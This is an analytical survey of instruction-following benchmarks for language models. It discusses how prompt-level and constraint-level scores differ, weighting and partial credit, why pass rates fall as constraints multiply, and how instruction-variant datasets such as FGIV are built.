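The benchmark has three categories. Some prompts make a single complex request. Others depend on instructions from earlier in a conversation. The rest test a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user writes anything. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately, but only for the last response in a conversation. A prompt counts as passed only if the response meets all its criteria. The percentages passed were:

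| Category | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex single request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| Earlier instructions | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 61.8 |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 53.8 |
| Average of the categories | | | 77.9 | 74.7 | 63.8 |

An example from He and colleagues' training data for judges shows how strict this scoring is. The user asked for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by length of time, with each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header. The response met six of the seven criteria, but its headers were only bold. AdvancedIF would give it the same failing score as a response that recommended no hikes.

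The experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so the scores, including GPT-5's 77.9%, measure performance on deliberately hard requests rather than on the prompts people ordinarily write.

### The same total from different failures

In a hypothetical test with ten prompts and five constraints in each, Model A misses one constraint in every prompt. Model B satisfies every constraint in eight prompts and misses all five in the other two.

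| Model | Constraints satisfied | Constraint-level score | Prompts passed | Prompt-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| B | 40 of 50 | 80% | 8 of 10 | 80% |

These are the two extremes. If every prompt has n constraints and the constraint-level score is C, the prompt-level score is at most C, which it reaches when the failures fall in as few prompts as possible, as they do for model B. It is lowest when the failures are spread across as many prompts as possible, where it equals 1 − n(1 − C), or zero if that is negative. With five constraints per prompt, a model with a constraint-level score of 96% could have passed anywhere from 80% to 96% of prompts. If the number of constraints varies between prompts, the prompt-level score can be higher than the constraint-level score, because one prompt with many constraints may contain most of the failures.

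Software that passes responses on without a human check could use eight of model B's responses and none of model A's. An editor who reads every draft might prefer model A because each of its drafts needs one repair, while two of model B's would need a complete rewrite.

The choice of score can also change the order of real models. In *CFBench*, DeepSeek-V3 satisfied a higher average share of constraints than GPT-4o (89.0% to 88.6%), but GPT-4o satisfied every constraint in more of the prompts (65.3% to 64.8%). These differences are too small to show that either model is better.

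### Should some constraints count for more?

All of these totals treat a missing comma and a missing answer as equally serious. CFBench, which has 1,000 Chinese prompts with an average of 4.2 constraints, also offers a score that takes importance into account. It labels each constraint as primary or secondary. To pass, a response must meet every primary constraint, and the following must come to more than 0.8:

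0.5 + 0.5 × (share of secondary constraints met)

The researchers based the threshold on feedback about how much disobedience users tolerate. One of their examples asks for an introduction to the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models in numbered points, with at most 100 words and ten sentences. The content is the primary constraint, and the other three are secondary.

| What the response misses | Constraints met | All-or-nothing | Priority score |
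|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | pass | pass |
| One secondary constraint | 3 of 4 | fail | pass (0.83) |
| Two secondary constraints | 2 of 4 | fail | fail (0.67) |
| The primary constraint | 3 of 4 | fail | fail |

The priority score distinguishes a response that fails the numbering constraint from one that fails the content constraint, although both meet three of the four constraints. GPT-4o passed 73.5% of prompts under this rule, compared with 65.3% when it had to meet every constraint.

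Under the priority rule, a response has to meet more than 60% of the secondary constraints to pass. It can therefore miss one out of three, but it can't miss any if there are only one or two. CFBench prompts have 2.4 secondary constraints on average, so for many of them the rule is probably no more lenient than all-or-nothing scoring.

Other benchmarks give each criterion a weight and add up the points. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) gives 3 points to critical items, 2 to moderate ones and 1 to minor ones. In *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of models that search for financial information, experts divide 100 points among the criteria for each question. *FinFIRST* reports the weighted score along with the unweighted share of criteria met and the share of questions with every criterion met.

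In a weighted sum, minor successes can make up for a critical failure. If a prompt has one critical item worth 3 points and three minor items worth 1 point each, a response that meets only the minor items gets 3 out of 6, the same as one that meets only the critical item. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that such sums assume each criterion contributes to quality independently of the others, which is rarely true of an answer that gets the main request wrong. CFBench avoids this problem by failing any response that misses a primary constraint.

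A veto can hide progress on long tasks. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests models that edit PowerPoint slides, avoids a rule from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, that gives a whole group of criteria zero if any critical one scores zero. Under that rule, a model that added a required circle to a diagram, but in the wrong place, would have received nothing. PPT-Eval's formula gives critical steps extra weight but leaves some credit for what the model did right.

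Weighting the criteria carefully may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they were weighted and combined. No method gave a consistent improvement, which suggests that the choice of criteria matters more than how they are weighted and combined.

### Credit for near misses

Yes/no grading also treats a 21-word SMS and a 60-word one as equally bad when the limit is 20 words. One alternative is to allow verdicts between yes and no. For certain kinds of criteria, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives 1 for meeting a criterion, 0.5 for partly meeting it, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, for a score of (1 + 1.5) / 7, or 35.7%. With yes/no verdicts, it would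 have scored 14.3%. Subtracting points for errors makes sense in medicine, where wrong advice can be worse than none. But partial credit requires graders to agree on what "partly" means, and avoiding that kind of disagreement was one reason for using yes/no questions.

For a verifiable constraint, a program can measure how far a response missed. In *ScopeIF*, Wen and colleagues divide the distance from the allowed range by a typical scale for that constraint. If the scale for the SMS were 20 words, the 21-word reply would have a violation of 0.05 and the 60-word reply a violation of 2.

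Wen and colleagues use these measurements as a training reward, but simply averaging them could reward the wrong response. Suppose one response narrowly misses both of its constraints and gets 0.9 for each, while another gets 1 for satisfying one constraint and 0 for badly missing the other. The averages are 0.9 and 0.5, so training would favor the response that satisfied neither constraint. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues make each satisfied constraint worth more than any near miss, so the size of a miss matters only when comparing responses that satisfy the same number of constraints.

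Partial credit is attractive in training because all-or-nothing rewards can leave a model with nothing to learn from. In Wei and colleagues' method, the model learns from differences in reward between its responses to the same prompt. If every response misses at least one constraint, an all-or-nothing reward is zero for all of them, even if some met many more constraints than others.

He and colleagues nevertheless got better results without partial credit. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had scored 51.4 on AdvancedIF. It reached 58.1 when they rewarded it only for meeting every criterion and 53.6 when the reward was the share of criteria met. They suggest that the strict reward pushes the model to meet all the criteria, and that an imperfect judge adds more noise to the fractional reward.

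The comparison is biased toward the strict reward, however, because AdvancedIF also uses all-or-nothing scoring. The fractional reward also did better in one category, prompts that depend on earlier instructions, by 64.4 to 56.4. He et al. report 55.7 for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the three category scores they give for it average only 52.8, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. It remains unclear which reward is better in general.

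### Choosing a total and breaking it down

When software uses a response directly, the prompt-level score is the right one, normally with strict scoring. Loose scoring would pass a response that begins "Sure, here is the data:", but a program expecting only data in a fixed format might crash. The constraint-level score is more informative for drafts that a person will correct, and better for comparing weak models, which may all have prompt-level scores close to zero. If users would accept small lapses but not large ones, a priority score like CFBench's comes closest to measuring what they care about.

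None of these totals shows which constraints a model misses. Model A could have failed in two quite different ways, and a breakdown by type of constraint would distinguish them. Suppose one of the five constraints in each prompt is a word limit:

| Model | Prompt-level score | Word limits satisfied | Each of the other four types satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it always misses the word limit | 0% | 0% | 100% |
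| A, if it misses each type twice | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If model A always misses the word limit, fixing that fault would raise its prompt-level score from zero to 100%. If its failures are spread evenly across constraint types, fixing word limits would raise the score only to 20%. The breakdown by type can't replace the prompt-level score, however, because model A would have the same breakdown as model B if its failures were spread evenly.

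A total score also depends on the mix of constraints in the test. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports constraint-level and prompt-level scores for 14 models on two sets of tasks. On average, the models satisfied 37.5% of the format constraints that programs checked and 90.6% of the criteria in the other set, which are mainly semantic. The best prompt-level scores were 48.4% and 76.5%, respectively. If these rates held, the average constraint-level score would be about 64% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds and about 85% on a test where nine in ten constraints were semantic, even though the models would be no better at following either kind.

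Older benchmarks show a similar pattern. On InFoBench, models did best on content and style and worst on numbers and linguistic rules. Models tested on CFBench were weak on word and sentence counts but much better at writing for a particular audience.

The score for a single constraint type can depend on few verdicts. IFEval's 541 prompts have one to three constraints each, spread over 25 types, so an average type appears between 22 and 65 times, and one verdict can move its score by 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, addresses this by reporting how many attempts passed and how many were made for every type.

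The types can also overlap. Qin and colleagues allow up to three labels on one question, so a model that fails to write a critique of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* loses points under both content and format. A developer who saw both scores fall might mistake this single fault for two.

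## What happens when more constraints are added to a prompt?

Prompt-level scores fall as prompts gain constraints, for two possible reasons. Each constraint may become harder to satisfy when the prompt contains others, or each may stay as easy as before but the model has more chances to miss one. The difference matters to a developer with a long prompt, because cutting a few unimportant constraints would help the model satisfy the rest only if constraints make each other harder to satisfy. Otherwise, cutting them only removes some chances to fail.

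Arithmetic alone can produce a steep fall. Suppose that a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and that failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. It then satisfies all n constraints with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of satisfying each constraint | All of 3 | All of 5 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
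| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

The constraint-level score helps distinguish between the two explanations. It stays the same if the model only has more chances to fail, and it falls if each constraint becomes harder to obey. But this works only if the constraints stay comparable as their number grows, which is hard to arrange.

### The same request with one to ten constraints

In many tests, prompts with more constraints also make different requests, so a lower score could be due to the request. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) keeps the request fixed. Its test, ManyIFEval, takes 216 requests from IFEval, such as one for a blog post about getting a good night's sleep, and writes each in ten versions, with one to ten constraints. A program picks constraints that don't conflict, and checkers grade all of them.

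The last column below applies the pⁿ formula to each model's constraint-level score at ten constraints (all figures in %):

| Model | Constraint-level, 1 constraint | Constraint-level, 10 constraints | Prompt-level, 10 constraints | Predicted prompt-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100 | 98 | 78 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 | 20 |
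| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 2 | 6 |

Both explanations apply to GPT-4o. If it had still satisfied 94% of constraints when given ten, the formula would predict a prompt-level score of 54%. It satisfied only 85%, which lowers the prediction to 20%, close to the actual 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's constraint-level score barely changed, so its prompt-level score fell mostly because it had more chances to fail.

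Harada and colleagues also made predictions from the success rates of the types of constraint in each prompt. Their predictions for prompts with ten constraints were off by 34 percentage points on average when they used rates from single-constraint prompts, but by only 2 points when they used rates from ten-constraint prompts. So constraints became harder to follow when combined with others, but failing one had little to do with failing another.

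The second test adds up to six style rules to Python programming problems, and one rule could make nearly every response fail. With all six rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied 80% of constraints, so the formula predicts a prompt-level score of 26%, but the actual score was 1%. The model kept its lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when the other five were added. One of those five requires the MIT License notice, a block of legal text, and a model that wrote each paragraph of it as a single line would break the limit. Whatever the cause, removing one constraint would have helped far more than one would expect from the 80% average.

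### ComplexIF

ComplexIF spreads its constraints over a conversation. Xu and colleagues built its verifiable tasks in five steps:

1. A language model strips all output requirements from a request in an existing dataset, leaving a bare task such as writing a poem about nature.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from 54 types in IFBench.
3. A model playing the user plans four to ten messages about the content of the task. Another rewriting step works the constraints into them, with the first constraint in the opening message and any others in later ones.
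4. A program discards the task if the rewriting has changed a number or a quoted phrase.
5. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and writes up to eight final responses. The task survives only if at least one of them satisfies every constraint.

The last step removes impossible combinations of constraints, so impossible tasks can't explain a low score. After balancing the types of constraint and the lengths of the conversations, the researchers had 1,245 tasks. The tested model receives the conversation, including the earlier replies, and writes only the final response, which has to satisfy every constraint so far.

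In one conversation about a poem, the user first asks for an explanation after every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user asks for each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. In the final message, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

Averaged over 14 models, the results were:

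| Constraints in the task | Number of tasks | Tasks passed | Constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 20.5% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 215 | 12.5% | 37.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to satisfy. Models satisfy a similar share of constraints however many the prompt contains, but the share of tasks they pass falls by more than half. With three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models all passed at roughly a third of their single-constraint rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. Only the two Gemini models still passed at about half of theirs.

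The solvability filter makes the conclusion less secure. Suppose the model writing the trial responses satisfies a type of constraint 20% of the time. A task with one such constraint has an 83% chance of being solved within eight attempts and passing the filter. A task with three has only a 6% chance, because a single response must satisfy all three. The three-constraint tasks that pass therefore probably contain easier constraints. Qwen3 32B satisfied 16.4% of constraints that came alone and 26.5% of those that came in threes, and it's hard to see why extra constraints would have helped it. If larger tasks contain easier constraints, scores could stay level even if adding constraints makes each one harder to satisfy.

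ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks with mainly semantic criteria, 6.8 per task on average. Models passed 75.7% of the tasks with one to three criteria but 28.3% of those with 15 to 20, although only 24 tasks had that many. They satisfied between 84% and 93% of individual criteria regardless of how many a task had.

Most of these tasks are conversations, but losing track of early messages doesn't seem to be why models fail. On the verifiable tasks, conversations with ten user messages were no harder than those with four, and models satisfied constraints from the first message as often as those from the last. Longer conversations may differ. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations where accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

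### Why the formula can be wrong

All 14 models passed more of ComplexIF's verifiable tasks than the pⁿ formula predicts, by an average of 3 points with two constraints and 6 points with three. Applying the formula to three models' constraint-level scores gives:

| Model | 2 constraints: predicted | 2 constraints: actual | 3 constraints: predicted | 3 constraints: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 42.5% | 22.1% | 31.6% |
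| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.0% | 27.6% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The gap is much wider for the longest semantic tasks, which had 16 or 17 criteria on average. Models satisfied about 84% of the criteria in these tasks, so the pass rate should be about 6% according to the formula, but it was 28.3%.

Differences between tasks can account for such a gap even if failures within each task are independent. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 90% of the time in easy tasks and 10% of the time in hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of both. Its constraint-level score is 50%, so the formula predicts that it will pass 25% of tasks with two constraints. But it passes 81% of the easy tasks and 1% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Xu and colleagues favor this explanation. Of the tasks they analyzed, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 3.9% were solved by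 all of them. But a single very hard constraint can also make a task unsolvable. One type of constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the models failed it in all 369 attempts.

Failures can also cluster when two constraints depend on the same feature of the response. If a prompt asks for exactly six sentences whose first letters spell "garden", a model that writes seven sentences breaks both. The most closely linked pairs of constraints in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) shared a feature in this way. An empty or unfinished response can fail every constraint at once.

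Differences between constraints in the same prompt, by contrast, make the model pass fewer prompts than the formula predicts. If every prompt contains one constraint that the model satisfies 90% of the time and one that it satisfies 10% of the time, the constraint-level score is again 50%, but the model passes only 9% of prompts. This is why Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so much worse on the six Python rules than its average implied. A score close to the formula's prediction doesn't prove independence, because the two kinds of difference can cancel out.

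### Do constraints become harder in company?

Vasileva's results contradict the level scores in ComplexIF. Her test combines between one and 12 constraints from 36 types, all of which programs can check. They range from including a given word to writing a sentence that correctly reports its own length. Across 15 models, the average constraint-level score with n constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922ⁿ⁻¹

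Each added constraint reduced the score to about 92% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models satisfied 40.7% of them on average but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. GPT-5.5 did best, satisfying every constraint in more than 50% of prompts until the prompts had seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, that share had dropped below 50% by three constraints.

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, but if they were fully independent, a 40.7% pass rate on each of eight constraints would mean passing all eight only 0.08% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Much of that difference comes from averaging over models whose overall constraint-level scores range from 16% to 80%, since the best models account for most of the successes. As evidence for independence, Vasileva calculated the correlation between failures on pairs of constraints separately for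 each model and found that it was usually close to zero. This pattern fits the typical model, but not all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 22.4% at both the constraint level and the prompt level, which suggests that it often failed every constraint in a prompt at once. It scored higher when allowed longer outputs, so it had probably run out of space before finishing some answers.

Vasileva's test also has to reject impossible combinations, which make up about 98% of those it draws at 12 constraints. This could change the mix of constraints, as ComplexIF's filter does. But Vasileva measured how hard each type was on its own and found no significant difference in average difficulty between short and long prompts. Her evidence that adding constraints increases difficulty is therefore stronger than ComplexIF's evidence that it doesn't. The results also conflict less than they appear to, because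 ComplexIF stops at three constraints. In ManyIFEval, too, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well on each constraint with three as with one.

Adding constraints lowers compliance with some constraints much more than others. In Vasileva's test, the success rate for structural constraints fell from its original level twice as fast as the rate for constraints on particular words or letters. Models almost always produced an exact number of paragraphs when this was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time over the whole test. They avoided a given word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint and 90% of the time over the whole test. Vasileva attributes the difference to the need to keep track of a count until the model finishes writing, which a one-off choice, such as including a word, doesn't require.

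### About 75 constraints at once

The average test prompt in *ULTRABENCH* (Yun, Peng and Shang, 2025) has 74.7 constraints that a program checks and 4.8 that an LLM judge checks. To write the prompts, Yun, Peng and Shang started from web pages and turned features that each page already had, such as its number of sentences or the names in it, into constraints. They then edited the page to satisfy more constraints. The edited page satisfies every constraint in its prompt, which shows that the prompt can be fulfilled.

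Seven models satisfied between 70% and 80% of the program-checked constraints, and every model had a prompt-level score of zero, as the formula predicts. A model that satisfies each constraint 80% of the time would satisfy all 75 in fewer than one in ten million prompts. It would need to satisfy each constraint about 99.1% of the time to succeed on half of the prompts. Even a model that improved from 70% to 95% per constraint would score close to zero.

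GPT-4.1 satisfied 92% of constraints on linguistic style but only 67% of those on structure, which agrees with Vasileva's results. Sorting the constraints into related groups, such as content and style, raised every model's score by 1 to 5.5 points. Yun and colleagues also found that when GPT-4.1 failed a constraint, it had usually attempted it but missed the exact requirement, for instance by writing the wrong number of bullet points. Llama 3.1 8B more often left a constraint out entirely.

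### One section or the whole document

Ten constraints spread over a long report may be easier to satisfy than ten on a single paragraph, so difficulty may depend on how crowded the constraints are as well as how many there are. LIFT-Bench, the document-writing test by Goldstein and colleagues, makes it possible to separate crowding from number. Among its 784 tasks, structured ones attach each constraint to one section of an outline, while flat ones have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole document.

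Density is the number of constraints on one section. In the sparsest structured tasks, a section has up to four, half of them checked by programs and half by an LLM judge. In the densest, it has up to eight. For outlines of a given length, the sparse and dense tasks use the same documents and draw on the same pool of constraints. The researchers scored each response from 0 to 1:

| Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 nano |
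|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short outline, fewest constraints | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Short outline, most constraints | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Long outline, fewest constraints | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Long outline, most constraints | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Average of all structured tasks | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Flat, fewer constraints | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
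| Flat, more constraints | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Average of all flat tasks | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These scores mostly reflect the share of constraints satisfied, so adding constraints doesn't by itself lower them. GPT-5 nano's drop from 0.71 to 0.47 means it missed a larger share of the constraints when there were more of them. The strongest models declined much less.

Constraints on one section can affect how well a model handles another. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections that had the same number of constraints as more were added elsewhere in the document. With each of the three steps up in constraint density, section scores fell by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. So for weaker models, part of the difficulty comes from the total number of constraints.

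In the table, GPT-5.5 averages 0.71 on flat tasks and 0.96 on structured tasks, even though the flat tasks have far fewer constraints. Among tasks with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models compared still did significantly worse on the flat ones. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that constraints on the whole document are the hardest kind.

But the tasks differ in several other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of scope alone:

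- All ten constraints in a flat task apply to the same text, while a structured task can spread them over several sections. The generator doesn't check every constraint against every other, so the crowded text may also contain more conflicts.
- A limit can be harder to keep in a longer text. Using the word "cards" between three and six times is easy in one section, but a whole document about card games would probably use it more often.
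- Structured prompts list each section's constraints as bullet points, while flat prompts put them into running prose.
- Structured tasks give 10% of the score for following the outline, which strong models nearly always do. If GPT-5.5 had earned the same easy credit on flat tasks, its average would have risen from 0.71 to about 0.74.

The last difference is too small to explain the drop, but the other three could each account for much of it. A fairer comparison would use one short text and the same constraints, and vary only whether the prompt applied them to a section or to the whole response. Scope also doesn't seem to be the only influence, since GPT-5 nano did better on flat tasks than on structured ones, perhaps because it benefited more from the shorter list.

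### Conflicts and the order of the list

MOSAIC, the test by Purpura and colleagues, draws between one and 20 constraints from a list of 21. Most of the seven models did worse once a prompt had more than 15, though conflicts between constraints could be as much the cause as their number. Any particular pair of constraints has about a 5% chance of appearing together in a prompt with five constraints and a 21% chance in a prompt with ten. With 20 constraints the chance is 90%, so the longest prompts contain almost every conflict the list allows.

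Some pairs of constraints appear to conflict. Models that had to include given keywords tended to miss a readability target, since the keywords could be long or technical. For Qwen3 8B, returning the response in JSON, a data format, conflicted with putting a special marker at the start. Models tended to satisfy other pairs together. For example, when Mixtral reported a product's features correctly, it was also more likely to support its claims with evidence.

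Some models are weak on particular types of constraint, and a long prompt would probably expose those weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B followed the instruction to organize text into lists with dashes 99% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 7% of the time. Nearly all of the models' responses had a clear purpose and no contradictions, but MOSAIC is lenient on these semantic constraints. It counts one as satisfied if its judge gives a score of at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

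Findings differ on whether the order of constraints matters. Purpura and colleagues report that the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed early constraints more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. Yun and colleagues shuffled the constraints in 1,080 prompts and found that three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly better on later constraints. Vasileva also shuffled constraints and found that their order had almost no effect.

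The two results for Llama 3.1 8B show opposite trends, which may be due to MOSAIC's method. Its score for the 18th position comes only from prompts with at least 18 constraints, while its score for the first position comes from prompts of every length. Since compliance drops in the longest prompts, later positions would look worse even if order had no effect. Yun and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring position relative to the length of the list, in prompts of similar length. They found differences of only a few percentage points, so a developer is unlikely to gain much from reordering a prompt.

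### Reasoning, planning and extra attempts

Models that write out their reasoning before answering usually satisfy more constraints. In ComplexIF, turning reasoning on raised the share of verifiable tasks passed from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. For GPT-OSS 120B, the share rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Reasoning helped the Qwen models more than increasing their size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, which added roughly 7 points, but it lengthened their responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. In ComplexIF's main comparison, the Claude and Gemini models had reasoning on while most open-weight models had it off, which may explain part of the Claude and Gemini models' lead.

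ManyIFEval shows a similar benefit. With ten constraints, o3-mini's prompt-level score rose from 53% to 78% as its reasoning effort went from low to high. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 38%, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, and went through the constraints one by one in its written reasoning. MOSAIC seems to show the opposite, since its two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Qwen3 8B, declined more sharply beyond 15 constraints. But Purpura and colleagues ran these two small models with compressed weights and didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so the decline may have other causes.

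Telling a model to plan is less effective. Vasileva compared a prompt that included an instruction to plan first with one of the same length that didn't. The instruction didn't consistently change how many constraints three strong models could handle. In ULTRABENCH, asking for an outline first lowered the constraint-level score of most models. A larger output limit did help DeepSeek V4 Pro in Vasileva's test. Its prompt-level score fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

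Spreading the constraints over several messages has had mixed results. *SWE-IF* (2025) found that models followed more instructions when they revised their code over several turns than when they received all the instructions at once. In ULTRABENCH, dividing the constraints over three turns lowered the scores of all seven models, and Tülu 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 53%. The coding models could make a specific change to a draft for each new instruction, whereas each turn in ULTRABENCH added about 25 constraints while the earlier ones still applied.

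A developer can also request several responses and keep one that satisfies every constraint. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of N would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so a model with a 20% chance per attempt would have a 67% chance with five attempts. Vasileva tried five attempts with three models. At best, this raised their prompt-level scores by 22 to 24 points, while the formula predicted gains of 51 to 54. The five responses were almost always worded differently, but they tended to fail on the same prompts.

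## How is a test set of instruction variants built, and what did it reveal?

Testers can look for a model's weak points by adding constraints to a prompt, or by changing one constraint and leaving the rest alone. If one prompt asks for a polite text message and a nearly identical prompt asks for a casual one, a model that follows both should write two different messages. A model that responds mainly to the topic may write much the same message twice.

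The idea is older than today's chat models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, took ten existing language tests and edited some of the items by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. In one test, a model sees a pair of images and decides whether a sentence about them is true. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes a true sentence about two chow dogs false. Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

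Yang and colleagues, the source of the SMS example, applied the idea to prompts with several constraints. They call their method DeMoRecon, short for decompose, modify and reconstruct, and the resulting dataset FGIV, for fine-grained instruction variants.

### Decompose, modify, reconstruct

GPT-4 builds the variants in three steps. It first splits a seed instruction into background facts and constraints. It then rewrites one constraint to contradict the original or make a parallel demand, such as changing "Be polite" to "Be casual". Finally, it revises the prompt to fit the new constraint, leaving the rest unchanged. It does this for each constraint, so a seed with four constraints produces four variants.

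To save money, Yang and colleagues combined the second and third steps into one request. GPT-4 could answer "INVALID" if a new constraint made the prompt unreasonable or asked for something a language model couldn't do.

The seeds came from a public collection of prompts that ChatGPT had made more complex by adding constraints to simpler ones. GPT-4 removed seeds that lacked necessary information, such as a request to summarize a passage that wasn't there. The numbers at each stage were:

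| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Seeds sampled | 2,000 |
| Seeds kept after filtering | 1,773 |
| Seeds set aside for the test, each with four constraints | 170 |
| Test variants (four per seed) | 680 |
| Seeds left for training | 1,603 |
| Training prompts (these seeds and their variants) | 8,705 |

The test variants come only from seeds with four constraints because GPT-4 made more mistakes on very complex prompts. All 680 test prompts are variants, so the test doesn't include the seeds.

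### Fresh answers and revised answers

Yang and colleagues collected responses to the training prompts in two ways. For the first training set, FGIV-A, GPT-4 answered each variant from scratch. The two SMS replies show the drawback of this approach. The casual reply differs from the polite one in tone, but it also leaves out the supervisor's name and adds a promise to make up the time. A model trained on both replies has to learn which of these differences the word "casual" calls for.

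For the second set, FGIV-R, GPT-4 saw the seed and its response and changed only what the new constraint required. The revised answers stayed closer to the originals but followed their prompts slightly less often. When GPT-4 graded its own answers to the 680 test variants, 95.00% of the fresh answers passed, compared with 91.03% of the revised ones. If the training answers failed at the same rate, about one in 11 of the revised answers used for training broke a constraint.

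Both sets also provided pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt for DPO. Yang and colleagues took two prompts from the same family (a seed and its variants) and used the response to the first as the good example and the response to the second as the bad one. The polite SMS is a good response to "Be polite" and a bad response to "Be casual". GPT-4 wrote both replies, so the model has to learn from the difference between the prompts rather than from one reply being better written. Each set yielded 6,445 pairs, with at most five per seed.

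This labeling assumes that a response written for one variant breaks another, which isn't always true. If "no more than 20 words" becomes "no more than 30 words", the 19-word polite SMS satisfies both prompts, yet the method could still label it a bad response to the second. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, distinguish three cases:

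- Every response that satisfies one prompt also satisfies the other, as with the limits of 20 and 30 words.
- Some responses satisfy both prompts, but each prompt also accepts responses that the other doesn't. Changing "at least 5" to "between 3 and 7" has this effect.
- No response can satisfy both.

They use programs to check that each bad example breaks its prompt. A version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on all three kinds of change passed 90.7% of IFEval prompts kept out of training. Leaving out the changes where no response could satisfy both versions of the prompt lowered this to 82.9%, the largest drop from removing any one kind. Clear contradictions therefore seem to help the most, but overlapping changes help too.

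Other researchers have used altered prompts differently in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, also teach the model which of two similar prompts a given response fits, and they report average improvements of 2% to 3% over DPO. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) changes the prompt to suit the response, replacing each constraint that the response breaks with its opposite so that the response satisfies them all. For example, if a casual SMS breaks "Be polite", the method would change that constraint to "Be casual".

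### Do coarser tests miss these failures?

Yang and colleagues tested six open chat models from 2023 and early 2024 on the variants and on three existing benchmarks. GPT-4 graded the responses to the variants. The scores were:

| Model | FGIV variants | InFoBench | FollowBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 14B | 73.53 | 82.44 | 55.32 | 47.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.41 | 79.16 | 42.55 | 43.25 |
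| Qwen1.5 7B | 61.91 | 80.58 | 53.00 | 43.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.82 | 81.07 | 44.94 | 48.06 |
| Orion 14B | 56.62 | 76.40 | 44.12 | 37.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.71 | 77.51 | 43.10 | 45.84 |

GPT-4 scored 95.00 on the variants, more than 20 points above the best of these models. Yang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks don't test whether a model notices small differences between similar prompts. The InFoBench results seem to support this, since all six models scored between 76 and 83 there and much lower on the variants.

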